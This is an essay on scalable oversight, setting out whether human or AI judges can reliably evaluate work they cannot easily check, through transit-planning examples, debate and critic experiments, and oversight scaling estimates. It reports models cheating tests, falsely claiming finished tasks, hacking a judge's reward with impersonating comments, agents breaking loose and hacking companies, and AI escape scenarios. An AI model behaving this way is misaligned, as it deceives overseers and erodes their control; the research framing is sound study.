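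Records of current trips may make the problem worse. If the city already serves its outskirts badly, perhaps half of those residents have stopped taking the bus, and the records include only 50 of them. The averages are then 23.2 minutes for Network 1 and 25.8 for Network 2, so Network 1's advantage grows from half a minute to 2.6 minutes. The worse the current service is for people, the less weight they get in planning the next network. Surveys of where people would like to go can correct some of this, but the benchmark cities come with fixed demand, so an algorithm can top the rankings even if nobody has asked residents where they want to go.

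The same issue arises in planning whole neighbourhoods. *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a system trained to lay out land use and roads. The system represents a neighbourhood as a network of connected pieces and decides on them one at a time. Its plans beat those of human experts on objective measures, such as how easily residents can reach services. In a blind vote among professional designers, its plans won clearly in some cases, but there was no clear winner in others.

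The vote is useful because the system hadn't trained on it. If its plans had scored well by sacrificing something any designer would notice, the designers could have voted against them. But the vote only shows how the plans look to experts, and expert judgement is the kind of evidence that fails on hard-to-supervise tasks. Neither the scores nor the vote can reveal a flaw that appears only after people have lived there for years.

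Designers' preferences also don't represent those of residents. *Multi Objective Quantile Based Reinforcement Learning for Modern Urban Planning* describes planning as reconciling "top-down" policy with the "bottom-up" preferences of individuals and communities. If those groups want different weights on the objectives, comparisons can measure the disagreement, but somebody still has to decide how to resolve it.

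### A proof that a computer can check

In mathematics, computer checking can almost completely replace human judgement of the work. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

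Written versions of Alpöge's claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Reading them at a page every two minutes, forty hours a week, would take about four years. A human judge would also have had good reason to be sceptical, because people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year and nearly all are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

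It took one day to settle the matter. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

1. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, to make sure it says what mathematicians mean by it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
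4. Several independent programs checked the steps of the proof. Two of these programs come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one.

Only the first check relies on human judgement, and it covers a short statement. The project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already added that statement to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The experts had to get a few lines right, and software could then check the other 17 million without anyone having to find the proof elegant or plausible, or even follow it.

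Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it, and mathematicians can be certain of the result years before they can explain it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, also written with Claude, that passed the same kinds of check. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, is writing a guide for human readers. His 265-page draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other claims in classical terms, none of which it proves outright.

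A city can check parts of a transit plan this way, as engineers do with parts of a processor. For example, a program can test whether any given timetable lets every resident reach a hospital within 40 minutes. But to check the whole plan, the city would need a statement of what makes it good, precise enough for software to check and short enough for people to vet. Without one, a plan can pass a computer's check of every written requirement and still fail at something nobody wrote down.

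That difference may also affect how quickly AI improves at each kind of task. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they tested AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers.

These are first results, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve. The experts could also tell that the papers were bad, so the experiment shows a weakness in the agents but gives little evidence about work that fools its reviewers. Amodei thinks skills carry over from checkable tasks to others, so he would expect the gap to close. If it doesn't, AI systems may soon find bus timetables far better than any planner's, but the city will still have to decide whether saving each commuter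 5 minutes is worth adding 40 minutes for each person on the outskirts.

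## Doubts that human approval can guide such tasks at all

A program that designs bus networks from travel times and running costs has not learned what people think of bus networks, so a planner's approval of one of its designs is new evidence that the design is good. Approval is weaker evidence if the program was trained on planners' opinions, because it may have learned what planners like to see.

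### Losing the independent check

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a hypothetical team that wants an AI system to design mass transit for a new city. The team isn't sure the system is safe, so it runs the system in isolation on data from an invented city, then on stranger invented cities. Each design looks sensible and comes with measurements and arguments in its favour. The team must then decide whether to build what the system proposes for the real city.

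Their answer depends on whether the system contains a human model, meaning a model learned from what people say, choose or approve of. Such a model captures how people evaluate plans, but not directly what they would want on reflection, which Kumar and Garrabrant call their actual preferences. A system trained on approval learns partly to design good transit and partly to design transit that people approve of, and training favours approval where the two differ. The team's review can't reveal the difference, because it measures approval too.

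Suppose that half of a system's plans are good and that reviewers pass 90% of the good ones. If the system knows nothing about the reviewers, its bad plans have ordinary flaws, and they pass only 10% of those. If it trained on their approval, its bad plans mostly have flaws that they overlook, and they pass 80%. Out of 100 plans:

| | System with no human model | System trained on approval |
|---|---|---|
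| Good plans that pass | 45 | 45 |
| Bad plans that pass | 5 | 40 |
| Share of passing plans that are good | 90% | 53% |

The reviewers are equally skilled and careful in both cases. For the first system, a pass raises the chance that a plan is good from 50% to 90%, but for the second, it barely changes that chance. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, which measures knowledge well if students have studied the subject and less well if they have studied past papers.

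People also prefer not to be fooled, and a system that had learned this preference perfectly would respect it. But the team would have to trust that the system had learned it correctly, because the team's review couldn't confirm that.

Avoiding human models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When reviewers reject a plan, engineers change the system and try again, which slowly selects for plans that get past the reviewers. If a system produces only bad plans and reviewers pass 10% of them, the reviewers will probably have passed one by the seventh attempt. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure much weaker than the pressure from training on approval, which acts far more often.

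Reviewers also read the arguments that accompany a plan, and AI systems have become very good at arguing. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose the issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

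The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length. A transit team could impose similar limits on the arguments its reviewers read. The experiments show that AI systems can win agreement through skill at persuasion, which would count in a plan's favour in a review based on approval. They don't show that the systems won by saying false things, and an engineer with time to check a design may be harder to sway than someone in a conversation.

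### When the training itself goes wrong

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary programming mistakes. A mistake that reverses the objective of a system for solving abstract puzzles makes it solve them badly, but the same mistake in a system with information about what people want may make it pursue whatever they most want to avoid.

OpenAI had a small accident of this kind while training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, along with the sign of a penalty that kept the text natural. OpenAI had told the raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model soon learned to write only sexually explicit text, which was still fluent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

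A good model of people is also useful for manipulating them, since it can predict which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will miss. It also creates a risk from outsiders, who can try to influence a system that cares about human welfare by threatening people.

### What a system loses without a human model

The main objection is that useful systems need to know what people want. Each yes-or-no fact about a city's wishes, such as whether night-shift workers need a bus home, can rule out half of the remaining plans, so ten such facts can leave about one plan in a thousand. A system needs these facts to choose well among the thousand, and if it has enough of them, it already understands people in some detail.

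Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge much of this. A transit system is for people, so even a description of the task contains information about them. Written specifications usually leave out something people care about, and nobody knows how to turn a vague request into a correct specification without a model of the person making it. They describe their arguments as reasons for caution and more research, not as decisive.

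The objection is stronger now than in 2019, because the leading AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing and so contain detailed models of people before a judge compares any outputs. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that a system trained in virtual worlds would be less likely to acquire such models, but a developer who trained a system that way would probably fall behind competitors who didn't.

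Kumar and Garrabrant's approach is more practical for narrow tasks. The program that designed the random-looking radio circuits needed no model of engineers' tastes, and the blind vote on AI-designed neighbourhoods was a fairly independent check. But iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate all have human models built in. Kumar and Garrabrant note that some technical results from these methods might still apply if an algorithm supplied the feedback.

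Keeping a system ignorant of people also has a safety drawback. If people inspect how a system reasons and correct it during training, it will probably learn something about those people, so developers who want to keep it ignorant may have to give up that supervision.

Another objection is that actual preferences may not exist separately from models of them. The two seem easy to separate in the transit example because travel time and reliability can be measured without asking what anyone approves of. Most human values can't be measured this way. Any account of what people "really" want is itself a model, built from what they say and do and from assumptions about which of their choices are mistakes.

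This makes it harder to say what an independent check should measure, but it doesn't make approval a safe target. People can find out, by their own standards, that they were fooled. In the experiment with shopping assistants, customers of the assistant trained on immediate feedback rated it much lower once they learned the outcome. One can see that something had gone wrong without a theory of actual preferences.

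Researchers can also test how much damage a known distortion does. They could train a system on comparisons from judges who haven't seen the maintenance costs of each transit plan, then ask fully informed judges whether the system proposes anything disastrous. If it doesn't, it may also avoid disasters when what people approve of differs from what they would want on reflection. The test is indirect, though, because the researchers choose a distortion they already understand.

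### Mistakes that reviewers don't notice

Bowkis and colleagues argue that undetected errors are likely even if AI systems have no hidden aims and don't try to deceive anyone. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on making the next generation of agents safe. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the probability is high enough, developers release that agent, and it helps to assess its successor.

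This plan could fail because the agents sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to make the next agent safe. In the second case, the developers would at least know that they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that the assessment could be convincing but wrong, leading the developers to believe they had succeeded.

Optimisation pressure is one reason for doubt. Suppose that an agent's research reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80 and miss 20. Training on the reviewers' judgements removes nine-tenths of the errors they can see and none of the others. The reports now contain 28 errors, and reviewers still miss 20 of them. Because they now find only 8 errors instead of 80, they may trust the agent more.

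In that example, training does no direct harm. But an agent can also satisfy a reviewer by making a flaw harder to see. If training had hidden a quarter of the 72 errors that disappeared instead of fixing them, 38 errors would get through review, nearly twice as many as before training. How often training fixes errors and how often it hides them has to be measured, and probably varies from task to task.

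Human researchers want approval too, but other humans are familiar with the kinds of mistakes they make. An AI agent can make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that designs a test for hidden aims and names the file "scheming_test.py". A model that sees the name learns that it is being tested and may behave differently. A person could fix this in seconds, but few people would make the mistake, so reviewers might not check for it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they could detect a test from details that look ordinary to a human reviewer.

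Some correct arguments may be impossible for people to follow. An agent might rely on concepts humans don't have, or on patterns learned from more data than anyone could read. A reviewer would then have no way to find a mistake. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was also too long to read, but Lean could check it because mathematicians had stated precisely what it had to prove. Nobody has stated as precisely what it means for an AI system to be safe.

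Agents also produce more research than people do, which leaves reviewers less time for each paper. Once agents design the measures of progress, a hidden flaw in one measure affects all the work aimed at scoring better on it. Ten papers may also all be wrong because they share a false assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own evaluations of two models from 2026 as evidence that current models make such errors. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished the task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models misreport their work when they can't do it. But the developers knew the tasks were impossible, so the cheating and false claims were easy to catch, and nobody has a comparable figure for errors that escape review.

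### Why safety research gets so little feedback

Scientists have always made errors that went undetected at first, and they have usually corrected them. They build on a mistaken result, something doesn't work, and they go back to find out why. This process works well in physics, where experiments are often decisive, and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

Researchers who improve an AI system's abilities get this kind of feedback all the time. They train a model, measure its score, change the training and measure again. Safety researchers want to know how a powerful system will behave when it has a real opportunity to do serious harm, but they can't test this by giving it one. They have to study weaker models or artificial situations and judge how far the results apply. If they are too optimistic, they may discover the error only after a dangerous system is in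 use.

A city with a bad monorail is in a milder version of this position. It finds out too late to get its money back, but other cities can learn from its mistake. Bowkis and colleagues worry about mistakes that may leave no chance to learn from them.

Safety researchers get some feedback because today's models misbehave in ways people can see. Many state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but warn that methods tested on such models may stop working on systems more capable than people.

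They propose two experiments that could show how serious the problem is. In the first, non-experts would review work with AI help, and experts would then count the errors the non-experts missed. In the second, researchers would give agents a research problem that people solved after the models' training data ends, and compare the agents' conclusions with the published ones. Both experiments require somebody to know the right answer, so they can only approximate the hardest cases.

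Bowkis and colleagues think direct human feedback is insufficient for these tasks, but they don't conclude that human judgement is useless. They think developers will need generalisation, scalable oversight or both, neither of which is ready. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's authors, helped to invent debate, a scalable oversight method.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has a more fundamental doubt. He and Irving argued about scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. *Transcript*, published by gustaf (2026), a member of the forum LessWrong, records that they began by taking turns to state beliefs the other might reject. The listener held a hand higher the more strongly he disagreed.

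Yudkowsky began with superalignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend when those systems are far more capable than people. He expected it to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed the plans of Resolution, the nonprofit where Irving is chief scientist, and afterwards discussed scalable oversight in depth.

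A year earlier, Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had explained their pessimism in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). They argue that AI progress won't stop at human level, that superhuman systems will very likely pursue goals, and that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones. They expect human extinction if researchers build such systems with anything like current methods, but they think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it.

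Go programs went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within about a year. If AI research went the same way, people would have little time to work with systems only slightly better than themselves. That would be a serious problem for methods such as iterated amplification, which rely on many small steps. But Go may be a poor guide, because its rules supply a perfect training signal and hard-to-supervise tasks have nothing like it. A system could also become superhuman at everything with a clear score while remaining unreliable at the rest, which would leave people dependent on it for work they couldn't check.

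Events in 2026 lend some support to the separate claim about institutions. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recount that AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. By their account, OpenAI gave only a partial explanation at the end of July, and the public learned in August that things had been much worse than the first announcements implied. This suggests that a leading company can be slow to control its agents and to tell others. But people did find out, and they survived a real failure that now gives them evidence. Yudkowsky's argument depends on whether people would also survive the first failure of a much more capable system.

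Irving's side accepts much of this. When Resolution launched in June 2026, it warned that the AI companies' experimental work is unlikely to show, before anyone trains a superintelligence, that things will go well. Its founders know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed alone, so they plan to pursue several at once. One is to prove that a training method such as debate leads to safe behaviour given enough training and data, under stated assumptions about how the model learns. Another is to understand how neural networks learn and generalise, since a proof that honest debaters win is of little use if training never produces honest debaters.

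If five approaches each have an independent 20% chance of success, there is a 67% chance that at least one will succeed. If they would all fail for the same reason, such as a shared mistake about what makes a system safe, that chance is only 20%. Resolution aims to do better than either calculation suggests by using partial success in one area to fill a gap in another. For example, a theory of learning might show when in training to intervene, while scalable oversight shows what behaviour to aim for.

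All this has to happen within a few years, so Resolution wants AI systems to do much of the work. In an interview with Tom Reed, Irving argued that theory is unusually suited to automation, because models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and verify proofs. The organisation also hopes that requiring ideas to hold up in both theory and experiment will filter out false progress. It isn't confident that this will work in time, and it cites the paper by Bowkis and colleagues on mistakes that are hard to catch. People would have to notice if a proof was correct but its assumptions didn't describe a real AI system.

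Failure could be informative too. Irving told Reed that proof of a fundamental obstacle could justify slowing down AI development or ruling out an unsafe training method. Resolution likewise says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that the money is meant to make progress on alignment or find evidence of why it is hard.

Both men regard present methods as inadequate, and both can imagine reasons to slow down. They disagree about whether institutions like today's can find something better. Resolution has yet to show that its approach works, so its existence doesn't settle the disagreement. Yudkowsky's prediction is also hard to test before someone either solves the problem or fails disastrously.

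### Christiano's odds

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. However, he spoke as a private citizen in his November 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

Christiano thinks better graders, the models and programs that score an AI system's work, will help for the next few generations of models (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He thinks it will also help to fix the loopholes that let models earn high scores without doing what people want. But he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

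He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development continued on its current course. He also thought the risk of AI systems taking over in that time was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. These are personal estimates, with no record of similar events to check them against. On such a schedule, though, "the next few generations" might cover only a short time.

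Christiano hopes that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence while they are rapidly improving one another. This is close to the plan Bowkis and colleagues criticise, and it would require people to tell a correct solution from a convincing mistake.

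## Is a good answer easier to recognise than to produce?

Christiano's hope requires people to recognise a solution they couldn't have found themselves. Recursive reward modelling and debate require the same of the person who makes the final decision, though with help from AI. People who favour these methods usually believe judging work is easier than doing it. Anyone who doubts this has more reason to rely on generalisation or measured results, or to stop relying on human approval for such tasks.

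### Leike's argument

Leike argued that a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a 2022 essay written while he was at OpenAI. His clearest examples are mathematical puzzles whose solutions, like the earlier bus timetable, are hard to find but easy to check. Sport is similar, since a crowd can see who is winning a match that hardly any of them could play in. Shoppers can compare two phones without knowing how to build one. Employers have to assess people's work in much less time than the work takes, and if they couldn't, promotions and dismissals would be more or less random.

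Leike's most specific evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that once had two committees review the same papers. He estimated that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. The committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

The committees' 77% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree on 62.5% of them, mostly by rejecting the same papers. At 77% agreement, each committee would have rejected nearly half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees agreed much more often, 94% of the time, on accepting the top-rated papers. But agreement doesn't show that reviewers are right, since physicists once agreed that the aether existed.

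Leike also pointed out that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, someone who worked out how to make advanced AI safe couldn't convince anyone else, because nobody could tell whether the solution was any good. Research by humans alone would have this problem too.

### Flaws that only a designer would find

Some people, including the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, reject the claim that good answers are generally easier to recognise than to produce. They think a flaw in a design may be visible only to someone who could have produced the design.

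Suppose a monorail plan has no spare track where a broken-down train can wait. Someone who has designed a railway will look for the spare track, but other readers will find nothing wrong because every statement in the plan is correct. Puzzles don't have this problem, since their rules state everything a solution must do.

Leike listed exceptions himself. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't test what is in the bottle without expensive laboratory equipment, and low-quality products often flood the market. He worried more about work designed to deceive. A malicious AI system that controls the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model, and a reviewer who has never heard of the trick would miss it. If a piece of code isn't safe to run, rewriting it from scratch may be easier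 than finding a flaw hidden in it.

Leike's claim also falls short of what oversight needs, because it compares the difficulty of two tasks for the same person, while an overseer may have to judge the work of a far more capable system. An amateur may be better at judging chess positions than at playing chess and still misjudge a grandmaster's position.

### Critiques written by AI

When a helper points out a flaw, the judge has only the smaller job of checking it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this on summaries of short texts in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. In one example, a summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the kingdom is in a video game. People found about 50% more flaws when they could read critiques from a model. Readers with this help also found the intended flaw 50% more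 often in summaries that a person had written to be misleading.

These readers could have written the summaries themselves, and the model was no better at the task than they were. Leike wondered whether they weren't being careful. The result therefore shows that AI can catch what people overlook, but not that it can help them judge work they couldn't do. It is also based on the number of flaws readers found, and a reader who finds more flaws won't necessarily choose the better of two summaries.

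Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could explain the flaw. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own answers were harder to criticise. But the researchers found no clear sign that the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them narrowed as models grew. A helper might detect that a transit plan is bad without giving the judge a specific flaw to check. Leike found the gap surprisingly small, but he was concerned that it wasn't shrinking.

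OpenAI repeated the idea on computer code, where the human reviewers had expertise. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT from the same family of models as ChatGPT. Contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's programs and described them, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, reviewed the programs without AI help. They took about 50 minutes each and could run the code.

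CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human contractors did. On ChatGPT's own bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time. CriticGPT also invented bugs, but contractors who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

One of the programs was supposed to open files only if they were in a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's location began with those characters, so files in a folder called "/safedir2" would also pass. This bug is easy to miss but easy to confirm once someone points it out, as Leike's argument predicts.

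Other details support Wentworth. The contractors missed some bugs because they didn't know the Python library that the program used, which they would have needed to know to write it. When they compared critiques, they could also see a description of the bug. The researchers planted bugs partly because people may struggle to check a critique that makes an obscure claim. The experiment therefore shows that the critic finds bugs, but it is weaker evidence that people can tell a true critique from a false one.

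Google DeepMind ran into that problem with an AI assistant that searches the web and reports on whether a chatbot's statements are true. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, explained that average accuracy can rise while the assistant makes people worse at the cases it gets wrong. Bridgers gave no figures, but suppose people are right 70% of the time alone and the assistant is right 85% of the time. With its help, people are right in 92% of the cases where the assistant is right and 40% of the cases where it is wrong. Their overall accuracy rises to 84%, which looks like a success, but they would have done slightly better by accepting every verdict. A model trained against these judges would be rewarded for finding the cases that fool the assistant, where the judges now do much worse than before.

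### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Researchers can't measure whether people judge superhuman work correctly, because nobody has the right answers to compare against. Instead, they use an approach called sandwiching, in which a non-expert works with an AI system and an expert supplies the right answers. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) describes this as lifting non-experts to the level of experts.

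Most of these experiments use reading comprehension. The "experts" have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and the "non-expert" judge has not. In a debate, two experts argue for different answers to a question about the story, and they can show the judge quotations that software has verified. The researchers compare this with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Consultancy stands in for ordinary RLHF, where nobody argues against the system.

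In the first attempts, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tried debates of one or two turns, which didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023 Michael's group hired members of New York University's debate team to argue at greater length. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, where a single adviser argues unopposed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors under consultancy to the adviser hiding the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent would have quoted that evidence. Debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't help the judges in the same way.

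In 2024, with more capable models, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as AI debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as AI advisers did. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, whether or not the advisers were right. Michael cautioned that the AI judge in Khan's study agreed with its adviser about 90% of the time, which made it easy for debate to do better than consultancy. In a follow-up, his group trained a better-calibrated judge, and debate still did better.

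All of this depends on hiding the story from the judge, which is a poor substitute for a lack of skill. A judge who hasn't read the story could still understand it, and one verified sentence may settle the question. The footnote on page 212 works the same way in the imaginary debate about the monorail. But someone who doesn't know how to plan a network can read every page of a plan and still not know whether it is good, and no quotation will settle that. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the text. Some of the gain may come from fetching evidence rather than from better checking. McAleese and colleagues called the hidden-story test a "toy setting", though an invaluable one for early research.

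In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, code and logic, with weaker AI models as judges. When the debaters couldn't quote from a text hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

### People who lack the knowledge

Two recent studies gave human judges questions outside their expertise instead of hiding a story from them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people whether claims about COVID-19 were true. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) covered little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, and had 507 participants across its experiments. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who had three turns of up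 to 100 words each.

| Topic | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

A single adviser did the most harm to people who started with mainstream views on COVID-19. When the adviser argued against their views, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

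Debate helped in both studies, but in the second it took people from somewhat worse than guessing to somewhat better. Developers could improve on this by combining judges. When groups voted after a debate, with more weight on confident votes, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Developers could also use only high-confidence judgements. When people rated their confidence at 85 out of 100 or above, 75% of their judgements were right, compared with 61% overall, but keeping only these meant discarding nearly three-quarters of all judgements.

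AI judges benefited much less from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but most models did not improve significantly, and Gemma, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. This is a practical problem because a model usually has to stand in for people during training.

Both studies used factual questions. The debaters could supply facts the judges didn't know, whereas judging a design also requires seeing how the facts fit together.

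### Judges who see everything

Elasky and colleagues came closer to testing skill. Their judges saw the whole problem and a proposed solution, and had to say whether it was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from coloured grids. Each pairing matched a judge with a stronger model, which proposed a solution and argued for it. The researchers then had the same model also act as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution.

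The last column of the table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score. The score gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Task | Debater (problems it solves) | Judge (problems it solves) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
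| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The fourth row is good evidence for Leike's claim. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet a critic made it a considerably better judge of solutions. The critic could point to an example grid that the proposed rule didn't fit, and the judge could check this.

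But a better solver isn't always a better critic. Qwen3.5-35B's solve rate on the programming tasks was 13 points higher than that of its judge, Qwen3-4B, but it was no better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so its criticism added nothing useful. The same was true of the gpt-oss pair. In both cases, the judge also checked the solution less often when it had a critic's opinion, and took that opinion as evidence instead of testing it. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. The gain for the first pair also fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions.

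Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference. The critic mostly helped judges reject wrong solutions, which is useful in training because approving a wrong solution teaches a model to produce more like it.

### Training against a weaker judge

None of these experiments trained the solution-writing model to win the judge's approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in 2024 that such training made people worse at spotting faulty programs.

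*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind experiment from August 2026, put debate through that test on competition-style mathematics. The judge was a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that solved about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares three training signals:

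| Training signal | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, but its larger benefit came later in training. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell because the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, which it did in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. That stability is valuable where nobody knows the right answers, because developers couldn't tell when to stop training.

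The researchers also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better, as in RLHF. The model learned to exploit these comparisons faster than it exploited judgments of single solutions, because the judge chose between the two solutions for reasons other than correctness.

The critic also exploited the judge. With no length limit, it won almost every debate by being wordy, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. They think debate training will by default produce a critic that fools the judge, unless developers restrict the players. But some flaws take more than 150 words to explain, and a planner might need several pages to show why a set of bus routes won't work together.

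In another test, the researchers gave the critic the correct answers during training. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when they rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing a weaker judge of the truth.

The task may explain part of the difficulty. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, but a solution with a faulty step can still end with the right number. Even a judge who accepted the critic's point might have had to solve the problem to reach a verdict, when judging is supposed to be easier than solving.

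### How oversight changes with the gap in ability

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens as the system becomes increasingly more capable than its overseer. The researchers had many pairs of AI models play four games, with one model as the overseer and the other trying to defeat it. In debate, the overseer was the judge. In the other three games, the overseer had to find a saboteur in the party game Mafia, spot a hidden flaw in a program, or stop a fictional AI from escaping a company.

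Each model received an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. Elo ratings use the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, on which an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins 9% of the time. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rise steadily, and level off once it plays perfectly.

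In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them on the main set of questions. In the programming game, as capability increased, opponents improved faster than overseers because they more often produced a flaw that worked. The working flaws were no harder to spot.

Engels and colleagues also calculated how well a chain would do, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed. Three steps that each succeed 80% of the time give 51% for the whole chain. Here are the estimated success rates when the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer:

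| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Escaping AI | 9.4% |

Debate's figure, the highest, isn't comparable with the others because a judge who guessed between two sides would be right half the time. The measure of general ability comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, so it is valid only if people can recognise the more capable model, which is in question here.

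These are party games, short programs and role-play, and the opponents were told to win but not trained to beat a particular overseer. The exact percentages probably won't carry over to real oversight, but the calculation shows how reliable each step would need to be. For a ten-step chain to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.9% of the time.

### Judging research proposals

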